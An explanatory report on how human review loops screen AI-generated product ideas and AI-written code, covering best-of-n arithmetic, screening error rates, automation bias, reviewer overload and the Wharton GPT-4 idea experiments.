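# Human review of AI-generated product ideas: how review loops work and where high volume breaks them

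## How an idea review loop works and what volume does to it

An idea review loop is the cycle in which an organisation collects ideas for new products, screens them, tests those that pass and uses the results to guide the next round. Companies ran such loops long before language models, with ideas from employees, customers and inventors. An idea at this stage is only a short description. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, define it as a novel match between a solution and a need. Their example is a student's idea for a stylish shoe whose heel folds down or comes off, for the many people who like high heels for dressy occasions but struggle to walk far in them.

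Terwiesch and colleagues report that, by standard estimates, descriptions like this used to cost tens to hundreds of dollars per idea, including meeting time, travel and overhead. A language model brings the cost of one more idea close to zero. Judging that idea still takes a person about as long as before, so reviewers' attention becomes scarce. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) call this a human bottleneck in *Innovating with Generative AI*, a survey of research on the whole innovation process. They argue that unchecked use of AI makes the bottleneck tighter at the screening stage.

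### One idea's path through the loop

Suppose a footwear company runs an idea review loop and the folding heel is one of a thousand entries. The details vary by company, but the steps usually come in much the same order.

The loop starts with idea generation, and whoever writes the brief has the most influence over this step. The brief Terwiesch and colleagues used, for example, asked for products for college students priced under fifty dollars, which rules out most product ideas. People, a model or both then generate ideas to fit the brief.

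The next step is to remove duplicates, which are common in large pools. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) recommends clustering and merging similar entries so that evaluators can see the range of ideas they have. De Freitas and colleagues suggest having a model remove contributors' names, put every entry into one format, group near-duplicates and preserve unusual features. Preserving unusual features is harder than it looks. A heel that folds and a heel that detaches meet the same need with different mechanisms, but a coarse merging rule would keep only one of them. Often no one judges such pairs individually, and the result depends on a similarity threshold that an analyst set once for the whole pool.

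The next step is screening, the first fast decision to pass or reject an idea. In many organisations a panel makes this decision, such as a stage-gate committee (a group that meets at fixed checkpoints in a project), a portfolio review or an investment board. The panel usually has a few minutes to judge the idea from its text and the members' own experience, without a prototype or sales figures. De Freitas and colleagues point out that even people who sincerely endorse creative thinking tend to associate novelty with impracticality. This can count against ideas like the folding heel, which sounds as if it might snap.

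If the heel passes, a market researcher puts it through a concept test, in which potential customers read the description and say how likely they would be to buy the product (their purchase intent). Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, ran a large test of this kind on ideas written by people, asking 88 college students to rate product descriptions on a ten-point scale and collecting at least 44 ratings per idea. A product manager uses the customers' responses to set the cutoff for which ideas advance. Customers may be unable to state preferences about products they have never encountered. De Freitas and colleagues note that customers in 2006 could not have expressed a preference for swiping on a touchscreen phone for this reason.

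Designers and engineers build the prototype, which provides a different kind of evidence. They can test whether a hinge holds, for example, and the factory can quote a price. Senior managers usually decide whether to launch, based on the prototype results, a cost estimate and a sales forecast. After launch, the people who plan the next round interpret the sales, returns and complaints. They may read these as confirming what they had already decided, and De Freitas and colleagues know of no empirically validated remedy for this habit.

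The feedback also covers only the ideas that somebody built. If the panel had rejected the folding heel, there would be no sales figures to show whether that was a mistake. A company that trains a screening model on its panel's past decisions therefore teaches the model the panel's taste, including any flaws. De Freitas and colleagues recommend training on post-launch outcomes where a company has them, but it has none for rejected ideas.

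### Why the best idea counts and the average does not

Girotra and colleagues argue that most organisations would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 merely good ones, because they will develop only a few and can discard the rest. A manufacturer, by contrast, would rather make 100 good units than one superb unit and 99 that have to be scrapped. Terwiesch and colleagues compare an idea to a financial option because its holder can drop it. Its value therefore never falls below zero, so a wide spread in quality is an advantage.

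That comparison depends on the word "can", because a bad idea costs nothing only if someone recognises it as bad. If it passes the screen, it uses up a concept test and perhaps a prototype.

Girotra and colleagues name four things that determine how good the chosen ideas will be: the number of ideas, their average quality, the spread in their quality, and the group's ability to tell good from bad. In their experiment, 44 product design students generated 443 ideas for sports and dormitory products, sometimes as a team throughout and sometimes alone first and then together. Working alone first produced about three times as many ideas, and they were somewhat better on average. The gap in quality between the two methods was much larger for each group's top five ideas than for the mean, so comparing only the averages would understate the benefit of working alone first.

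The order of a reviewer's questions affects which ideas get selected. De Freitas and colleagues cite work by Grumbach and others in which evaluators who judged feasibility before novelty selected ideas with a higher average level of innovation and less variance. Judging novelty first lowered the average and increased the variance, so a company looking for one exceptional product has some reason to ask about novelty first.

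### The arithmetic of the best of n

How much does a bigger pool help? The usual model treats each idea as an independent random draw from a distribution of quality. If the distribution is normal (the bell curve), the expected quality of the best of n ideas, in standard deviations above the mean, is

e(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal curve and Φ the probability of a draw below x. The formula, a special case of one that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, sets out, has a simple reading: one idea has quality x, the other n − 1 all fall below it, and any of the n could be the winner.

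The expected best of 10 ideas is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 100 is 2.51, according to the exact values in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For 1,000 ideas, the integral gives 3.24. *Extreme values* (2019), a tutorial from the statistical software company SAS, gets about 3.2 by simulation and 3.26 from an approximation. The returns shrink quickly. By the same approximation, an expected best of 4 takes 20,000 ideas and 5 takes two million.

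These figures assume a reviewer who always picks the best idea, but real reviewers' scores match quality imperfectly. Let r be the correlation between score and true quality, where 1 means perfect judgment and 0 means guessing. The top-scoring idea earned its score partly on merit and partly because reviewers overrated it. If scores and quality are jointly normal, an idea that scores s standard deviations above the mean is, on average, only r × s standard deviations above the mean in quality. The top score among n ideas is on average e(n) standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen idea's expected quality is r × e(n) standard deviations above the mean.

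*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this as a "screening law" for AI agents that choose among candidate solutions. It equates the law with the breeder's equation from quantitative genetics, in which response to selection equals intensity times accuracy times spread. A farmer who picks breeding stock using an unreliable measurement has the same problem as a product manager with an unreliable panel.

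| Ideas in the pool | Quality of the true best | Quality of the top-scored idea, r = 0.3 | Quality of the top-scored idea, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

Suppose a company has 100 ideas, and its reviewers' scores correlate with the ideas' true quality at r = 0.3. The idea they choose will be, on average, 0.75 standard deviations above the mean in quality. Reviewing 1,000 ideas would raise that to 0.97, while improving r to 0.6 with the same 100 ideas would raise it to 1.50. Reaching 1.50 with r still at 0.3 would take about two million ideas, because the highest score would have to be, on average, 5 standard deviations above the mean.

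Under the same normal model, a reviewer at r = 0.3 who compares two random ideas picks the better one about 60% of the time, and a reviewer at r = 0.6 about 70% of the time. Differences in pairwise accuracy can greatly change how many candidates a reviewer needs. In an example from *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a judge who gets 61.5% of pairs right needs 907 candidates to match what a judge at 79.4% achieves with eight.

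One way to raise r is to have several people score each idea and average the results. If each has r = 0.3 and their errors are independent, six reviewers together reach about 0.6. Having six people read each of 100 ideas takes 600 readings, fewer than reading 1,000 ideas once, and leads to a much better pick. Independent errors are hard to get, though, because panels that work together for years come to share a view of what looks promising, and averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone makes.

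Girotra and colleagues compared groups' rankings of their own ideas with ratings from independent judges and found a correlation below 0.2 in the best case. The groups were ranking ideas they had just produced and had five minutes to agree on a top five, so an outside panel may well do better. Still, the result suggests that a correlation of 0.3 is not unrealistically low for real reviewers.

More ideas can also make the judgment worse. In the table, going from 100 to 1,000 ideas multiplies e(n) by about 1.29. If the extra reading lowers r by more than about 23%, say from 0.3 to below 0.23, the company ends up with a worse product idea than it would have picked from the original 100.

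*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers experimental evidence that generating more ideas helps when someone compares them. The study gave 148 three-person teams a 40-minute product design task and varied when each team could use a language model. Teams that had the model during the search stage built up about 20 ideas, compared with about 4 for teams without it, and cut them to fewer than three proposals. Expert raters scored their work 0.83 standard deviations above that of teams without AI. Other teams had the same model, also for 15 minutes, but only after they were supposed to choose among their ideas. They submitted 73% more proposals than the teams without AI, with no detectable gain in rated creativity.

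Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a small model of how the team uses its time. Comparing a new idea with the ones already chosen takes minutes the team could use to develop those, and each minute is worth more as fewer remain. Past a certain point, a team that expects some credit for every proposal serves its own goals best by keeping the new idea without examining it, even if no one on the team is careless.

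### What the model assumes

The numbers above assume that the ideas' qualities are independent, which isn't true of near-duplicates. Girotra and colleagues point out that two ideas that serve a similar need or use a similar solution are likely to be of similar quality. If a pool of 1,000 entries consists of 100 ideas in ten wordings each, its expected best is 2.51, the same as for the 100 ideas alone, but the reviewers have ten times the reading. Milder resemblance also lowers the expected best. If the qualities of any two ideas in the pool have a correlation of c, the expected best is multiplied by √(1 − c), because whatever all the ideas share cannot help one of them stand out. With c at 0.5, a hundred ideas have the same expected best as about 16 independent ones. This matters for AI-generated ideas, which Terwiesch and colleagues found resemble one another more than human ones do.

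Unlike the first assumption, the assumption that idea quality follows a bell curve may understate the benefit of volume. If a few ideas are worth hundreds of times as much as the typical one, as is plausible for product sales, quality has a much heavier tail than a normal curve, and the best idea improves faster with pool size than the table shows. That extra benefit depends on reviewers being able to recognise the rare winner.

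That proviso matters because the model also uses a single r for every idea, when a panel may judge ordinary ideas quite well but strange ones poorly. If most of the outstanding ideas are strange, the panel will be least accurate on the ideas that matter most to the company.

### The arithmetic of the screen

The best-of-n calculation follows a single winner, but a real screen passes a batch of ideas on to the concept test. The screen can let through a poor idea (a false pass) or throw out a good one (a false rejection). A false pass turns up later as a failed test or a disappointing prototype, while a false rejection usually goes unnoticed because nobody builds the product.

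The rates below are illustrative; no study measured them. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 ideas are good, and that reviewers approve 70% of the good ideas and 10% of the poor ones. They would approve 14 of the 20 good ideas and 98 of the 980 poor ones, so the concept test would receive 112 ideas, of which one in eight is good. Most of those ideas are poor, even though the reviewers are quite competent, because poor ideas outnumbered good ones 49 to 1 at the start.

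Now suppose the pool grows to 10,000 ideas and the extra reading tires the reviewers, so they pass only 50% of the good ideas and 20% of the poor ones.

| | 1,000 ideas, fresh reviewers | 10,000 ideas, fresh reviewers | 10,000 ideas, tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas in the pool | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Good ideas passed | 14 | 140 | 100 |
| False passes | 98 | 980 | 1,960 |
| False rejections | 6 | 60 | 100 |
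| Total passed | 112 | 1,120 | 2,060 |
| Good share of those passed | 12.5% | 12.5% | 4.9% |

The middle column separates the effect of volume from that of fatigue. Volume alone leaves the share of good ideas at one in eight, but fatigue lowers it to about one in twenty.

The tired reviewers pass 100 good ideas where the fresh ones passed 14, so the company is better off with the higher volume if it can test all 2,060 concepts that passed. If its budget still covers only 112 tests and it picks the concepts at random, it will test five or six good ideas with customers instead of 14, despite having ten times as many ideas.

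De Freitas and colleagues give reasons to think fatigue would push the rates in this direction. Under load, people move from careful analysis to shortcuts, such as how fluently a text reads or how expert its source appears, and they become less likely to favour highly novel ideas. Model-written text reads fluently whatever its merit, which would raise the false passes, while the aversion to novelty would raise the false rejections. The 50% and 20% above are guesses at how far the rates move.

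A company can't easily measure its own error rates, because it never observes an idea's true quality. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) addresses the same problem in choosing among applicants. It uses how well raters agree with one another to calculate a lower bound on the false positive rate (the share of poor candidates who get through). Frequent disagreement means that raters are making errors, but the true rate may be higher than the bound because raters who agree may be making the same errors.

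### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

An obvious way to handle 10,000 ideas is to have a model read them first and recommend a decision on each. The reviewer then sees the folding heel with "reject" next to it, perhaps followed by a written rationale. That rationale may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. It can lead to rubber-stamping, a review process in which a person formally decides but almost never departs from the machine's recommendation. Rubber-stamping can also have other causes. A reviewer who has 20 seconds per idea, or who must write a page to justify every override (a decision against the machine), may approve the machine's choices despite thoroughly distrusting it.

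A high agreement rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are rubber-stamping the model's recommendations. Most ideas are poor, so two competent judges who never communicate will both reject most of them. If a model passes 70% of good ideas and 10% of poor ones, like the fresh reviewers in the example, and its errors are independent of theirs, reviewer and model will agree on 82% of the ideas even if the reviewer never sees the recommendation. If each instead passes 90% of the good ideas and 2% of the poor ones, they will agree on 96%.

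A lower rate of agreement with the model is weak evidence that a reviewer is exercising independent judgment. A reviewer who overrides one in ten recommendations at random will look independent in the records but will make a good model's decisions worse.

The company can learn more by checking whether the recommendation changes reviewers' decisions and whether they notice when the model is wrong. It could show the shoe with the folding heel to half its reviewers with a recommendation to pass it and to the other half with a recommendation to reject it. Reviewers who judge the idea for themselves should pass it about equally often in both groups. If nearly everyone in both groups follows the recommendation, the model's output is determining the decision.

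## Reviewers facing too many submissions: crowdsourced suggestions and AI-written code

Reviewers had trouble with volume long before models could recommend decisions to them. When submissions arrive faster than people can judge them, reviewers may fall behind, read each one less closely, or favour the ones that look familiar. A company will notice a growing queue within weeks, but it can easily miss the other two problems because decisions still arrive on time.

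The best evidence on reviewers favouring familiar ideas comes from two studies of suggestions and proposals that people wrote. The evidence on delayed reviews and shallow reading comes mainly from software development, where AI tools now write much of the code. None of this evidence is directly about AI-generated product ideas.

### Retreat to the familiar

Many organisations invite suggestions from outsiders, partly to hear ideas their own staff wouldn't think of. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) examined which of these suggestions organisations take up, using a crowdsourcing software provider's data on 922 organisations and 105,127 suggestions. The organisations ranged from city governments to companies in 14 industries, according to *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka's article about the study in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge.

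Piezunka and Dahlander call it "crowding" when an organisation faces a large pool of suggestions. They used text and network analysis to estimate how novel each suggestion was to the organisation that received it, and they distinguished three kinds of distance between a suggestion and the organisation. Organisations tended to pass over suggestions that were distant in any of these ways, and crowding made each tendency stronger. The campaigns that drew the most participation were therefore the least likely to move an organisation in a new direction.

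In the INSEAD Knowledge article, Piezunka offers two explanations. One is that people facing a full inbox after a holiday deal with the easy messages first. The other is that many organisations expect staff to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions. With a quota of 5%, 100 suggestions require five actions and 10,000 require 500, and an employee who has to find 500 will mostly choose ones that take little work. Extra reviewers would help with the full inbox but do little about the quota.

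These organisations did not receive their volumes of suggestions at random, so crowded campaigns may also attract different kinds of suggestions. A well-known brand may hear the same popular request from hundreds of customers, and it could be right to act on it even though the idea is familiar.

Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating novelty*, studied reviewers more closely, at a multinational engineering consultancy where any employee could apply for money to research a problem from their work. Most projects developed engineering methods, simulations or numerical models, and few aimed at a new product. The average grant in 2008 was under $25,000. Panels of senior managers and distinguished engineers could fund a proposal fully, partly or not at all. They fully funded 244 of the 556 proposals submitted from 2006 to 2008 and gave nothing to 126.

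To measure novelty, the researchers drew 574 keywords from the skill profiles of 3,131 employees. They listed every pair of keywords in a proposal and calculated the share of pairs that did not occur in the firm's profiles. A proposal with five keywords has ten pairs, so if three of them are new to the firm, its novelty is 0.3. The average score was 0.23. One high-scoring proposal, for a design toolbox, combined acoustics with environmental sustainability, although the firm had expertise in both. The measure picks up unusual combinations of existing expertise, but it could miss a new idea that an applicant described in ordinary terms.

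Funding was highest at a novelty of about 0.26 and fell on either side. Criscuolo and colleagues also measured a panel's workload as the total length of all the other proposals before it at the same meeting. Panels considered an average of 44 proposals at a time and as many as 118. The coefficients in their fullest model imply the following effects of a workload one standard deviation above the mean.

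| Novelty of the proposal | Change in the share of requested money awarded |
|---|---|
| 0.14 (25th percentile) | −0.25 |
| 0.23 (average) | −0.18 |
| 0.38 (90th percentile) | −0.24 |
| 0.50 | −0.42 |

A value of −0.18 means the panel awards 18 percentage points less of what the applicant asked for. The model uses an underlying scale that can run below 0 and above 1, so the actual award changes less for proposals near either limit.

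Some of the general fall may have nothing to do with attention, because more proposals at one meeting also means more competition for the same money. The researchers controlled for the remaining budget, but the differences between rows are better evidence about how panels read. Busy panels seem to have moved towards the middle, away from both extremes. Criscuolo and colleagues interpret the differences as a retreat from novelty, and the bottom row supports this, since a very novel proposal loses more than twice as much as an average one. But a fairly conventional proposal at the 25th percentile loses about as much as one at the 90th.

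The researchers also report that funding peaks at a lower level of novelty when workload is heavy. This result is less secure, because in their simpler model, where novelty interacts only with workload, the same calculation moves the peak slightly up, from 0.26 to 0.28. The sharper penalty for very novel proposals appears in both models.

The researchers also compared proposals within meetings, using one panel for which they knew the order of discussion. That panel handled 267 of the proposals. Those with novelty above about 0.34 did worse the later they were discussed, while less novel ones did better. By the reported coefficients, discussing a proposal 20 places later would lower its funded share by about 0.12 if its novelty was 0.5 and raise it by about 0.15 if its novelty was 0.14. This looks like fatigue, although a chair could produce the same pattern by leaving awkward proposals until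 last.

Panels whose members had more varied expertise were also more willing to fund highly novel projects, perhaps because at least one member was likely to understand part of each proposal.

Criscuolo and colleagues had no data on how the projects turned out, so they can't say whether the retreat spared the firm poor projects or led it to reject good ones.

BP faced the same difficulty on a larger scale when it asked the public for help after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010. People sent in more than 100,000 ideas for dealing with the leak, and more than 100 experts evaluated them. That is about a thousand ideas per expert if each idea had one reader. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days, so to finish in that time each expert would have had to judge about a dozen ideas a day, which is demanding but possible. One of BP's engineers told *The Guardian* that the appeal had produced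 no silver bullet. That outcome doesn't show whether the public had no good answer to a technical problem a mile under the sea, or whether an expert rejected a good answer because it looked unlike the methods the industry knew.

### Shallower reading

Reviewers who lack time or knowledge can judge a submission by the people involved. In an interview with Criscuolo and colleagues, an electrical engineer on the consultancy's panel said they usually had their own view of electrical proposals. For structural engineering proposals, they relied more on who had applied and especially on who had commented. This shortcut is sensible, but interviews can't show how often reviewers use it or whether they use it more when their workload is heavy.

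Software companies keep better records. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges it into the main code. The system logs each comment and approval.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied these logs at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

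AI may not account for all of this increase, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and other things changed at the company in the same months. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI led to a 1.46-fold increase. The cause made little difference to reviewers, though. The submissions also got longer, with the median pull request growing from 35 lines to 61.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

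| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI bots reviewed many of those, and the share of all pull requests reviewed by bots rose from about 19% to 84%.

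The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and the bots may have started catching small faults that reviewers used to point out. But the changes had become longer, and longer changes usually attract more attention from reviewers. The drop in comments relative to approvals therefore suggests shallower reading without proving it. The fall in coverage is firmer evidence of weaker review, because no one but the author has checked a change that gets no human review.

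Reviewers seemed to give AI-authored code at least as much attention as other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. The decline affected the company's whole review process.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a different pattern in public code projects from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, much the same as in early 2024. The review rate was typically lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much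 of it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### Delay

At the company He and colleagues studied, the queue grew at first. They measured the time from a developer's first saved edit to the merging or closing of the pull request. The time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026.

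The overall figure improved because the company sent more changes through AI review and automatic approval, bypassing careful human review. For pull requests on which a person had written a comment, He and colleagues found that the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to a decision, again comparing work by the same author in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so extra rewriting doesn't seem to explain the extra time. AI-authored changes may be more complex in ways that their length doesn't reflect.

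Letting submissions wait longer can't solve a permanent increase in volume. Suppose reviewers can finish 200 submissions a week and 310 arrive. The backlog grows by 110 every week, and after ten weeks a new submission waits more than five weeks. Eventually someone has to add reviewers, limit submissions, let a model sort them, or accept less reading per item. This company increased its pool of reviewers by half and accepted less human reading for the rest.

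He and colleagues did not measure how novel each change was, so their data can't show whether the overloaded reviewers also came to prefer familiar changes, as the consultancy's panels seem to have done.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

Despite all this, the company's usual indicators barely moved. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers merge into the main code, fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%, and because volume was 3.1 times as high, the number of unmerged pull requests grew about fivefold. Reviewers may have rejected some of these, and their authors may have abandoned others.

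Even a constant merge rate would be weak evidence of review quality. A panel that stopped reading product ideas and passed one in ten at random could keep the same pass rate for years. As He and colleagues point out, the merge rate comes from the review process itself, so it can't show whether that process has become more lenient.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because something broke. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. If lighter review had let through a lot of code that failed quickly and visibly, developers would probably have reverted more of it. He and colleagues reasonably take the smaller share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though that is a limited claim.

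The number of failures can grow even when their share of all changes stays stable. By the researchers' estimates, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. Growth also slightly lowers the measured revert rate, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. If developers made 1,000 changes last month and 1,100 this month, and this month's reverts undo last month's mistakes, dividing those reverts by 1,100 makes failures look about 9% rarer than they were.

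Many faults never lead to a revert. A security hole can go unnoticed for months, and code that is hard to maintain may work well until someone needs to change it. Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Pull requests that fix bugs rose 2.6 times per developer, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these pull requests repaired old code or the new AI-written code.

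They tested one version of this concern. In the week after an AI-authored change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other changes, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. These developers therefore seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs. The test counts only fixes by the same author within a week or two, so it would miss a colleague who spent a day on the problem three months later.

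The revert rate may also have stayed flat because human review never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. In that case, the company could cut human review without seeing more reverts. But code review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, which neither the merge rate nor the revert rate measures.

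## What reviewers receive: product ideas from the Wharton and Procter and Gamble experiments

Unlike a code reviewer, who can run the program, a person who screens product ideas usually has only a paragraph of text, which a language model may have written. Two experiments examined such text. In one, researchers based mainly at the Wharton School compared product ideas from students with ideas from GPT-4. In the other, another group studied professionals at Procter and Gamble, the consumer goods company, who developed ideas with and without AI.

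### Student ideas and GPT-4 ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues began with ideas from 2021, before language models were in wide use. That year, 50 MBA students took part in a challenge to find physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of the entries at random. In May 2023, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 200 more, half from the same brief the students got and half from a prompt that also contained six highly rated ideas from another group of students.

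The students' ideas and GPT-4's differ in tone. The student who proposed the folding heel wrote it as a question, beginning "Might we create a stylish high-heel shoe", and left open whether the heel should fold or come off. GPT-4 described its "Study Bumper" as if it already existed, calling it "a portable, inflatable study booth designed to create a private, noise-reducing space" and listing a built-in desk, compartments for stationery and an ergonomic seat.

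College-age Americans on the survey platform Prolific rated the 400 ideas for purchase intent. Each person rated about 40 ideas in random order, and each idea got about 20 ratings. The researchers scored the five answers, from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A separate panel rated how novel each idea seemed compared with other products they had seen, on a scale where 25% means slightly novel and 50% means moderately novel.

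| | Students | GPT-4, same brief | GPT-4, brief plus examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 best rated | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Mean novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |

GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase intent. Its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to reach this top 10% (17.5% compared with 2.5%). Including examples in the prompt may have helped, but the three-point difference between GPT-4's ideas with and without examples narrowly missed statistical significance.

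GPT-4's ideas were rated higher across the whole range. Its lead was about 11 points among the weakest ideas (the 5th percentile), 6 points at the median and 8 points at the 90th percentile. When a whole distribution moves up by several points, many more ideas cross a high cutoff, so the sevenfold figure doesn't necessarily reflect a special talent for exceptional ideas.

The students' ideas were more novel on average by only about four points, but the sources did differ in what they contributed. Terwiesch and colleagues split the 400 ideas at the median on both measures.

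| | Student ideas | GPT-4 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| High purchase intent, high novelty | 48 | 48 |
| High purchase intent, low novelty | 30 | 74 |
| Low purchase intent, high novelty | 69 | 34 |
| Low on both | 53 | 44 |

The students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were both appealing and new. If a company screened on purchase intent alone and kept the top half, 122 of the 200 remaining ideas would come from GPT-4, and 74 of those 122 would be among the less novel ideas.

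### What purchase intent leaves out

Purchase intent is a good measure to use because Kornish and Ulrich, whom Terwiesch and colleagues cite, found that average purchase intent among consumers in the target market was the best indicator of the value an idea would later create. However, the percentages are easy to misread as sales forecasts. An idea that every rater "might or might not" buy scores 50%, which is above the mean for each of the three groups. An idea that a fifth of raters would definitely buy and the rest definitely would not scores only 20%, although a small company might much prefer it.

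The level also depends on how the researchers weight the answers. Under another common scheme, the students' ideas average 7.6%, and the two groups of GPT-4 ideas average 1.8 and 2.9 percentage points higher. The order of the three groups stays the same.

The same 200 student ideas averaged 40.4% with one panel and 55.6% with another, a difference larger than the gap between the students and GPT-4. The first panel saw the student ideas mixed with GPT-4's and the second saw them mixed with rewritten student ideas, so comparison with stronger ideas may have lowered the first scores. The panels themselves may also have differed. A cutoff of 50% would have rejected the average student idea in the first survey and passed it in the second. Comparing scores from different surveys is therefore risky, and a company is safer if the same panel rates all the candidates.

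Purchase intent also leaves out most of what a manufacturer needs to know. The brief allowed products that were not clearly feasible, and the raters did not have to say whether anyone could make an inflatable booth with a desk and a seat for less than $50. They could like the Study Bumper without considering its safety, production cost or competitors' patents.

### Does polish fool reviewers?

De Freitas and colleagues warn that fluent AI text inflates evaluators' scores. If they are right, GPT-4's lead could come from better sales copy rather than better products.

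Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite the 200 student ideas in the style of its own ideas, and they told it not to add details. A new panel of about 200 people rated the originals and the rewrites, and no rater saw both versions of the same idea. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3). GPT-4's own ideas had led by about 6 and 9 points, so even the top of that interval is less than half the smaller lead. This is direct evidence against the warning, at least for consumers who rate short descriptions.

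The comparison between original and rewritten ideas has limits. As the researchers point out, the students had passed a selective admissions process and had training in pitching, so their originals may have left little room for improvement. The average could also hide changes in both directions. The scores of the original and rewritten versions correlated at only 0.53, so many ideas moved up or down. Some of that movement must be chance, because different people rated the two versions and each version had only about 20 ratings.

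The instruction not to add details also matters because it kept out plausible specifics, which language models produce very easily. The Study Bumper's description includes compartments and an ergonomic seat but gives no sign that anyone checked whether they would work in an inflatable booth. In this experiment, such specifics count as part of the idea. Reviewers may take them as signs that somebody has thought the product through, so AI text could earn undeserved credit for them even if smoother wording earns none.

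Expert screeners may also react differently from consumers. A student who is asked about earplugs can think about how noisy their dormitory is. A screener has to judge whether a mechanism is sound or a market exists, sometimes outside their own field, and may treat the quality of the writing as a clue to the writer's competence. But experts also know more about what can go wrong, so plausible details should impress them less. Terwiesch and colleagues did not repeat the rewriting test with experts, who do much of the screening in companies, so the dispute remains unresolved for them.

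### How alike the ideas are

Terwiesch and colleagues measured how much the ideas in each pool repeated one another, which ratings of single ideas can't capture. They used a language program to turn each description into a text embedding, a list of 512 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of ideas in a pool, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing in common. The average similarity was 0.22 for the students, 0.41 for GPT-4 with the same brief and 0.43 for GPT-4 with examples.

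Two of the 400 ideas, the BookBuddy and the Adjustable Laptop Riser, are close in this sense. Both are adjustable stands meant to make long hours of study more comfortable. The BookBuddy is for textbooks, tablets and laptops, and the riser is for laptops.

GPT-4's ideas were this similar even though the researchers had asked for variety. The model could keep only about 80 ideas in its working context, so the researchers gave it short summaries of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. Writing style explains little of the difference between students and GPT-4. After another model rewrote all 400 ideas in one neutral voice, 80 to 90% of the difference remained.

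Asking the model for each idea in a separate session, which may seem a fairer comparison with 50 students, made its ideas much more alike. When the researchers did this with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the average similarity rose to 0.55, compared with 0.32 when it wrote ideas in long lists. Each session probably starts from the same few likely answers, with no earlier ideas to avoid. This is a problem for a company that invites thousands of employees to submit one idea each, if many of them ask the same chatbot the same question. Their prompts would differ more than the ones in the experiment, which should help somewhat.

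Terwiesch and colleagues found the same pattern beyond student products when they reanalysed data from three other studies, which covered business ideas for reusing materials, unusual uses for everyday objects and the consequences of imaginary events. The AI-generated sets were less diverse in every comparison, although the difference was tiny for GPT-3 on unusual uses.

None of this shows how many near-duplicates a reviewer will see. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If ten were copies of one another, they would account for 45 pairs and raise the average similarity by less than 0.01. A pool with a low average can therefore still contain ten copies of the same desk lamp, while a high average may only mean that all the ideas are loosely about dormitory life. The researchers didn't count near-duplicates, so a company that wants to know how much reading it could save has to count its own.

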